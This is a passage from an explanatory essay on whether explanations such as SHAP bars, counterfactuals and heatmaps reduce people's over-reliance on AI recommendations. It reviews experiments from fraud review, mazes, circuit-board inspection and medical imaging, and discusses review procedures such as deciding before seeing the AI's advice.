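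The box can be smaller than necessary, because a neighbouring part of the tree may also lead to approval. The advice on the sample income card, for instance, covers education only up to a master's degree, but people with doctorates might get the same result. A more serious limitation is that Günther and colleagues calculated the boxes only for single decision trees. A fraud model with hundreds of trees has no single path to read the limits from.

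### Advice for an applicant, evidence for a reviewer

An applicant can use a counterfactual even if the model predicts loan repayment poorly, because the aim is to get a different result from that model, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether the result was right. Wachter and colleagues wrote for people affected by a decision rather than reviewers. They discuss using counterfactuals to help those people understand the decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

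Their paper does mention one use that also applies to reviewers, finding errors in the data. If the bank's records list a customer's old phone as new, the counterfactual shows that correcting the entry would reverse the recommendation. But if the phone really is new, a thief's payment and an honest customer's can come with the same counterfactual.

Counterfactuals may also seem more helpful than they are. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people found them more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, but that they were only slightly better at helping people predict the AI's decisions. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of psychological research, describes the same gap between ratings and performance.

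A reader may also treat a counterfactual as a fact about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, counterfactuals made people more likely to believe that the inputs an AI used were real causes, although most AI systems capture only correlations. A fraud reviewer could similarly come to think that new phones cause fraud.

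*Imaginative Thought* also describes experiments in which counterfactuals changed decisions. People chose between two programmes for an outbreak expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. An AI then recommended the option they had rejected. Without an explanation, between a fifth and a quarter switched. When people were told that past outcomes would have been worse with their own choice, a third to nearly half switched. An explanation that past outcomes had been good because of the AI's choice had no such effect. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the result shows that the counterfactual persuaded people, but not that they relied too much on the AI. The counterfactual was also about past outcomes, whereas the one on the sofa card is about the model's inputs.

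### Rejecting wrong advice and right advice

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested whether counterfactuals make people examine AI advice more critically. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and scored the movement's quality. They then saw an AI's score with an explanation and gave a final score.

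In one display, the explanation was a chart of the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The other display added text on how those inputs would have to change for the AI to give a different score. Each person judged eight cases with each display, and the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

The paper's abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is actually the net gain in correct decisions, 29 out of 136. The detailed counts show a larger drop in over-reliance, together with a rise in under-reliance:

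| With counterfactuals added | Wrong AI scores rejected | Right AI scores rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 more out of 35 (+31 points) | 6 more out of 21 (+29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 more out of 50 (+56 points) | 4 more out of 30 (+13 points) |

The therapists' scepticism rose by almost the same amount for correct and wrong scores. This helped because the AI was usually wrong. With an AI that was right in 80 cases out of 100, the same changes would mean catching about 6 more errors but rejecting about 23 more correct scores. The laypeople's scepticism rose more for wrong scores than for correct ones, but with the better AI they would still reject about as many additional correct scores as they caught additional errors. These are rough projections from very few people, who might also be less sceptical of a better AI.

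Counterfactual examples didn't eliminate over-reliance either. When the AI was wrong, both groups' final scores were less accurate on average than their first ones, though accuracy fell less than with SHAP alone.

Participants trusted the system less with counterfactuals (45 out of 100, compared with 74) and spent longer on each case (75 seconds, compared with 57). The extra time may have helped as much as the content of the counterfactuals. Every display included SHAP, so the experiment also can't show whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation.

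### Newer experiments

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, asked 179 people to judge four loan applications with AI predictions, two of which were wrong predictions. Participants decided before and after seeing a counterfactual, a rule or a list of important inputs. Some were told that the AI was 96% accurate and others 63%, although the model was the same.

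Participants made 0.31 more correct decisions out of 4 after seeing counterfactuals (p = 0.002), but the other two styles made no significant difference. Most of the gain came from people who thought the AI was 63% accurate. Participants were still least satisfied with counterfactuals.

However, the results for that group contain an error. With two right and two wrong predictions, a person's correct decisions and agreements with the AI can't total more than 6. Following all four predictions gives 2 correct decisions and 4 agreements, and following only the right ones gives 4 correct decisions and 2 agreements. The published averages after counterfactuals are 2.84 and 3.48, which total 6.32. At least one must be wrong, so they can't show how much over-reliance changed.

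The figures for people who thought the AI was 96% accurate are possible, and they imply that over-reliance fell from about 97% to 89% with counterfactuals and from 76% to 67% with the list of inputs. On this evidence, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance no more than the list of inputs did. Part of each drop could also come from people taking a second look, since nobody reconsidered a case without an explanation.

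A larger experiment found no clear benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges. An exact counterfactual might give a floor area of 120 square metres, while an interval counterfactual might give 115 to 130.

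Participants' estimates were significantly better with intervals than with no explanation, but exact counterfactuals made no significant difference (p = 0.079). In a later task, participants could set the price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, while exact counterfactuals again made no significant difference. The advantage of intervals disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

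The evidence that intervals work better than exact values is weak. Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior, but they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. Intervals are still promising because they give the reader some of the information about stability that Günther and colleagues want on their card.

People generally made larger errors when they set the price themselves, so choosing the AI more often was sensible on average. But the higher rate of reliance doesn't show whether they avoided the AI on the houses it priced badly. A bank would need to know this before giving its reviewers interval counterfactuals. Yet only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals include any evaluation with users, according to a finding cited by Röber and colleagues.

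## When explanations and review steps reduce over-reliance

A reviewer can call the customer to check whether the sofa payment is legitimate, but that takes several minutes, while accepting the model's recommendation takes one click. An explanation could reduce over-reliance by making the recommendation easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, develops this idea into a model of when people check an AI's answer and tests it in five experiments.

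### What a check is worth

In the model, people either rely on the AI or engage with the task, which means solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. They weigh the effort of each option against what they would gain, mostly without noticing. On this view, people often follow wrong advice because checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

The paper gives no fixed formula, but a simplified version shows the logic. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, a right answer is worth R to the reviewer, and a check always reveals the right answer. Checking pays if

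(1 − p) × R > the smaller of a and e

where a is the effort of solving the case alone and e is the effort of checking it with the explanation.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking its answer is then worth 10 cents on average. Someone who would want 15 cents for the effort of solving the task alone will rely on the AI, but will check its answer if an explanation reduces that effort to 5 cents' worth. An explanation that takes 20 cents' worth of effort to read won't change what they do. Nor will any explanation if solving the task alone takes only 3 cents' worth of effort, because they would check anyway.

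So explanations should reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use, and people should check more when more is at stake. By the same formula, once the model improves to 98% accuracy, the same check is worth only 1 cent, so reviewers have less reason to look for the remaining errors. The reviewer also has to make the effort of checking, although the bank bears most of the loss from a missed fraud.

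### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people online which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

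The mazes were easy (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

| Change | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with the AI's answer only | Higher |
| Highlighted path added on easy mazes | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added on medium mazes | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added on hard mazes | Lower |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, on medium and hard mazes | Lower |
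| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, on hard mazes | Lower |

The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the same path but were hard to use, because people had to trace it themselves. People who received them over-relied on the AI about as much as those who saw only its answer, which counts against the theory that any explanation makes people more trusting.

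The researchers had expected the highlighted path to help on medium mazes too, but it didn't, and they suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. This is a weakness in the theory, because unless someone measures effort in advance, almost any null result can be explained by a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too difficult. The researchers similarly suggest that Bansal and colleagues got their results because judging reviews was too easy and the LSAT explanations were too complicated.

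Their last experiment tried to measure how much people value explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The software adjusted the lower offer after their choices until it found the point where they had no preference. Someone with no preference between 100 credits without the explanation and 70 with it values the explanation at 30 credits. Participants valued highlighted paths about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions. Yet highlighted paths hadn't clearly reduced over-reliance on medium mazes, so people may give up credits for an explanation that saves them work even if it doesn't help them catch mistakes.

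The most striking result came from a small exploratory test in which the suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. But software that can colour the path this way has already detected the error and could withdraw the suggestion instead. A fraud model couldn't mark its mistakes like this because it has no equivalent test for them.

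Mazes also suit explanations unusually well. People can check the AI's answer by looking at the walls, and the explanations the researchers drew always exposed the AI's errors. A fraud reviewer, however, often needs information that isn't on the screen.

### Explanations that prove the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues that an explanation helps a person working with an AI outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

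They compare a useful explanation to the solution to a puzzle such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, a person may have to search a whole maze to find the way out, but can check a proposed path by following it.

Explanations in the same format can pass or fail this test. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence confirming this in a trusted biography, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to finish the review, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

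Some explanations can confirm an AI's answer but can't rule it out. If the AI's route to a maze exit goes through a wall, the route is wrong, but another route to the same exit may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them does little to show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would do well if they saw the shortest path to each exit.

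They sorted 29 published tests by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| | Tests | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation doesn't allow verification | 24 | 3 |
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, so the explanations may not have helped.

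This split between verifiable and unverifiable explanations is probably too neat. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and the tasks differ in many other ways. They classified written arguments about LSAT questions as unverifiable, but Cohen and colleagues later found that such arguments helped students catch errors. Fok and Weld accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. In a fairer test, independent raters would judge how checkable each explanation is before anyone runs the experiment.

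### What a reviewer can check with SHAP bars

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP, unlike their highlighted paths, gives users a rough understanding of the AI's output without necessarily showing whether the output is right. On the sofa card, the "new device +25" bar can still prompt the reviewer to check the customer's device records. Like a counterfactual example, the bar can help the reviewer find a wrong entry, but it can't confirm that a hold is justified. The records might also include a note that the customer reported a broken phone last week. That note, not the bar, would give the reviewer a good reason to doubt the recommendation.

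The bar therefore only helps the reviewer choose where to look. If 3 of a model's 20 wrong holds come from faulty records, checking the inputs will catch at most those 3, unless the reviewer notices another problem while checking.

According to Fok and Weld, explanations based on inputs rarely help people catch errors because a model can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one. In the second case, a reviewer who rejects the recommendation makes a mistake. Even a reviewer who avoids that mistake has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. An explanation does help when it reveals a glaring fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that relies on a mark outside the lung.

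If reviewers over-rely on AI recommendations because checking them takes too much effort, a bank could make SHAP bars more useful by making the checks they suggest easier. The card might show the customer's latest device report beside "new device" and the delivery address beside "large amount". The analysts in the second fraud study asked for something similar, a screen that directs them to the relevant data. This design is worth testing against a card with the same information but no bars, because the information may account for most of the benefit.

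### Heatmaps in a factory

The best evidence that explanations can help professionals catch an AI's errors comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 meant a likely defect. About half the workers also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the board the AI had flagged as possibly faulty.

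The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
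| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of good items that they pass, so someone can't score well by approving everything.

In the factory, workers who saw the heatmap made fewer mistakes of both kinds than workers who didn't, and 73% of them had higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone, which reached 95.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

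When a heatmap marks a corner of a board, a worker can check it quickly because the evidence is visible there. The worker compares that corner with the picture of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing, and doesn't have to search the whole board. The heatmap also makes the AI's answer more specific, turning "probably defective" into "probably defective here". A SHAP bar doesn't allow the same quick check, because a reviewer can't tell whether a payment is fraudulent from the fact that the phone is new.

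The result on over-reliance is based on very few AI errors. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers with the heatmap overruled it in 126 of 130 decisions on those boards, compared with 95 of 110 for workers without it. That difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about half an extra error caught per worker, and five other errors might have been easier or harder to notice. Most of the benefit came from less under-reliance, since each worker with the heatmap followed about ten more correct predictions.

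### Radiologists followed more wrong predictions

The radiologists' overall performance improved significantly too, but their over-reliance seems to have risen. They overruled 51% of the AI's wrong predictions with the heatmap and 58% without it. The researchers report no significance test for this difference, which again comes from five AI errors. They attribute the benefits in both experiments partly to people overruling more wrong predictions, but that happened only in the factory experiment.

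Radiologists with the heatmap did better because they raised fewer false alarms. Both groups found the same share of lesions, but the rates imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 23% of healthy patients' X-rays with the heatmap, compared with 32% without it. On average, they classified 39 or 40 of the 50 images correctly with the heatmap and 35 or 36 without it. The AI alone classified 45 correctly but missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions. Balanced accuracy weights those misses heavily, so radiologists with the heatmap scored slightly above the AI's 82.2%.

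The effort of checking the AI's answer may explain the difference between the two groups. A missing component is obvious once somebody points to the gap, but a faint shadow on a lung is still hard to interpret when a heatmap marks it, and the reviewer has no picture of the same patient's healthy chest to compare it with. A reviewer who can't tell by looking may treat the mark itself as evidence.

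Neither experiment included people working without AI, so neither can fully establish complementary performance. Both also made faults more common than they normally are.

### Brain scans and skin

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of a similar task, in which 125 participants looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked in three separate sessions, with the cases in random order. One session had no AI help, one showed the AI's prediction, and one showed the prediction with annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which summarizes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

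Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved diagnosis, especially in difficult cases where the patient had a bleed. The paper's abstract reports no reduction in over-reliance, so the study mainly supports using annotations to make correct advice more convincing.

Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for clinicians' accuracy with correct, annotated AI advice compared with no AI. If clinicians were right on 80% of scans without help, that would raise their accuracy to about 88%. This figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. The annotations didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because clinicians spent it checking the annotations.

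Results on skin images are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations significantly improved accuracy among 76 participants, compared with the AI's prediction alone. More experienced dermatologists gained no more than others.

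Heatmaps did not protect lay people from wrong advice in the skin experiment described earlier. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people whether moles were cancerous. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 15.3 points with a heatmap, 17.0 points with pictures of similar moles, and 14.6 points with only the prediction and a confidence score. The researchers still suggest such pictures as a safer choice for the public than written explanations, because the pictures encourage people to compare.

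The task explains much of this result. A person looking at a photograph of a mole can already see where the mole is, but needs to know what a dangerous one looks like, and a coloured patch doesn't teach that. Fok and Weld argue that the same is true of explanations in general, because people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognise a correct one.

### What the averages hide

Pooled results are less favourable than those of the factory experiment. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from 9 papers. People performed better overall with AI help and explanations. Explanations were more effective with text than with tabular data, the kind SHAP charts usually explain. The overall improvement can't be credited to the explanations alone, because the AI's answer is useful too. In the meta-analysis that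 Mishra and colleagues cite, explanations added nothing beyond the prediction.

An average near zero can conceal benefits in one setting and harm in another. These are the differences in accuracy between people who saw an explanation and people who saw only the AI's prediction or score:

| Task and reviewers | Explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, factory workers | Heatmap | +7.7 |
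| Chest X-rays, radiologists | Heatmap | +4.7 |
| Moles, lay people | Written by a language model | +2.9 |
| Moles, lay people | Similar images | +1.5 |
| Moles, lay people | Heatmap | +0.7 |
| Skin diseases, primary care physicians | Written by a language model | −8.1 |

The first two rows use balanced accuracy, and the others compare how much each group improved with AI help. Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Heatmaps appear near both the top and bottom of the positive results, so a bank can learn little from an average across all explanations. It would learn more from experiments in which reviewers could check the answer about as easily as its own staff can.

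Lay people's gain from the language model's text also came with more over-reliance, as described earlier.

### Making reviewers think first

Changing the review procedure can also reduce over-reliance. Sun distinguishes remedies that help people understand the AI system from those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they accept an answer, such as a delay before the explanation appears.

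The standard reference is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about photographs of food. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong predictions more than simple explanations did, but also reduced reliance on correct ones. The experiment also found that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

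Vasconcelos and colleagues think forcing functions work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. If reviewers must wait 30 seconds before accepting a recommendation, they can read the file during the wait without taking any longer.

Whether such a step improves decisions depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a delay lowers the over-reliance rate by x points and raises the under-reliance rate by y points. For yes/no decisions, accuracy improves only if

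(1 − p) × x > p × y

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, over-reliance must fall by more than four times as many percentage points as under-reliance rises for reviewers to make more correct decisions overall. If over-reliance falls from 70% to 50% and under-reliance rises from 15% to 20%, reviewers catch 4 more errors in 100 cases but also reject 4 more correct recommendations, so their overall accuracy stays the same. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the fall must be more than 19 times the rise. An organisation can still prefer the delay if missed errors do much more harm than unnecessary overrides, but it should compare the two using its own estimates of that harm.

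### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many people recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to two groups. One group judged each image alone, then again with the AI's help. The other judged each image with the AI's suggestion first, then again with the suggestion hidden.

The order did not significantly affect final accuracy among lay people or physicians. For lay people, the plausible difference ranges from about 2 points worse to 3 points better, which rules out a large effect.

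The researchers still call their results clear evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's answer, because they found more "deferential" participants among those who saw the AI's answer first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points for lay people, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with explanations written by a language model. But the label is crude, because it applies to anyone who was wrong every time the AI was wrong, and each lay participant saw only two such images. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would still get both wrong about 9% of the time and be counted as deferential.

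Deciding first also takes time. Analysts in the second fraud study were much faster with the score than with the data alone, so a bank that hid the score at first could lose much of that time saving. Deciding first doesn't help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, because people look less carefully once the AI has agreed with them.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article on the study, describes a proposal that goes further. The user would commit to a diagnosis, and the AI would then point out other conditions to consider. This would give the user something to check even when the user and the AI agree, though the experiment didn't test this approach.

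### Explanations on request and evidence for several answers

A screen can also hide the explanation until the reviewer asks for it. This keeps routine cases short, but reading the explanation takes slightly more effort, and reviewers are least likely to ask for it when the AI agrees with them. Fok and Weld cite research in which interactive explanations took more time and effort to use, and other work in which these explanations reinforced people's biases. Xu and colleagues suggest having the software choose how much to show. It would give a short reason in ordinary cases and more evidence, including features that conflict with the AI's answer, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from that answer.

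A more radical change is to withhold the recommendation. In evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against several options, and the person has to choose. For the sofa payment, the system might list the new phone and the large amount on one side, and a delivery address that matches the customer's new flat on the other. This would have exposed the mistake if the system had the address.

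The LSAT result for language model explanations may be a partial example, if students saw the model's comments on every answer option. Reviewing takes more effort this way, because the reviewer has to weigh two lists when one click used to be enough. A system that argues against good advice can also make people reject that advice, as the AI that played devil's advocate did.

### Feedback and known weaknesses

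Reviewers could learn when to doubt a model if they saw its mistakes. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people who got feedback after every answer relied less on the AI once they had seen it make obvious mistakes. But a few memorable errors could make reviewers too distrustful of a model that is usually right. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants feedback only during training because people react strongly to seeing an algorithm err. A bank could give its analysts faster feedback by mixing old payments with known outcomes into their reviews.

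It could also tell them where the model tends to go wrong. Fok and Weld describe a reviewer who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms, and so accepts its alarms and examines the cases it passes. In the factory, reviewers would find errors more often by examining the boards the AI rejects. The AI's published rates imply that it rejected 29 boards, 3 of them wrongly, and passed 171, 2 of them wrongly. Rechecking the rejected boards would find an error in about one of every 10, and rechecking the passed boards in about one of every 86. The factory might still want both checks, since a missed defect does more harm than a discarded board.

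Information about a tool's limits is most useful when it names a specific gap. For example, CORONET, the tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, could display a warning that its score does not account for cancer emergencies. Staff could read this in a few seconds and would know exactly what to check.
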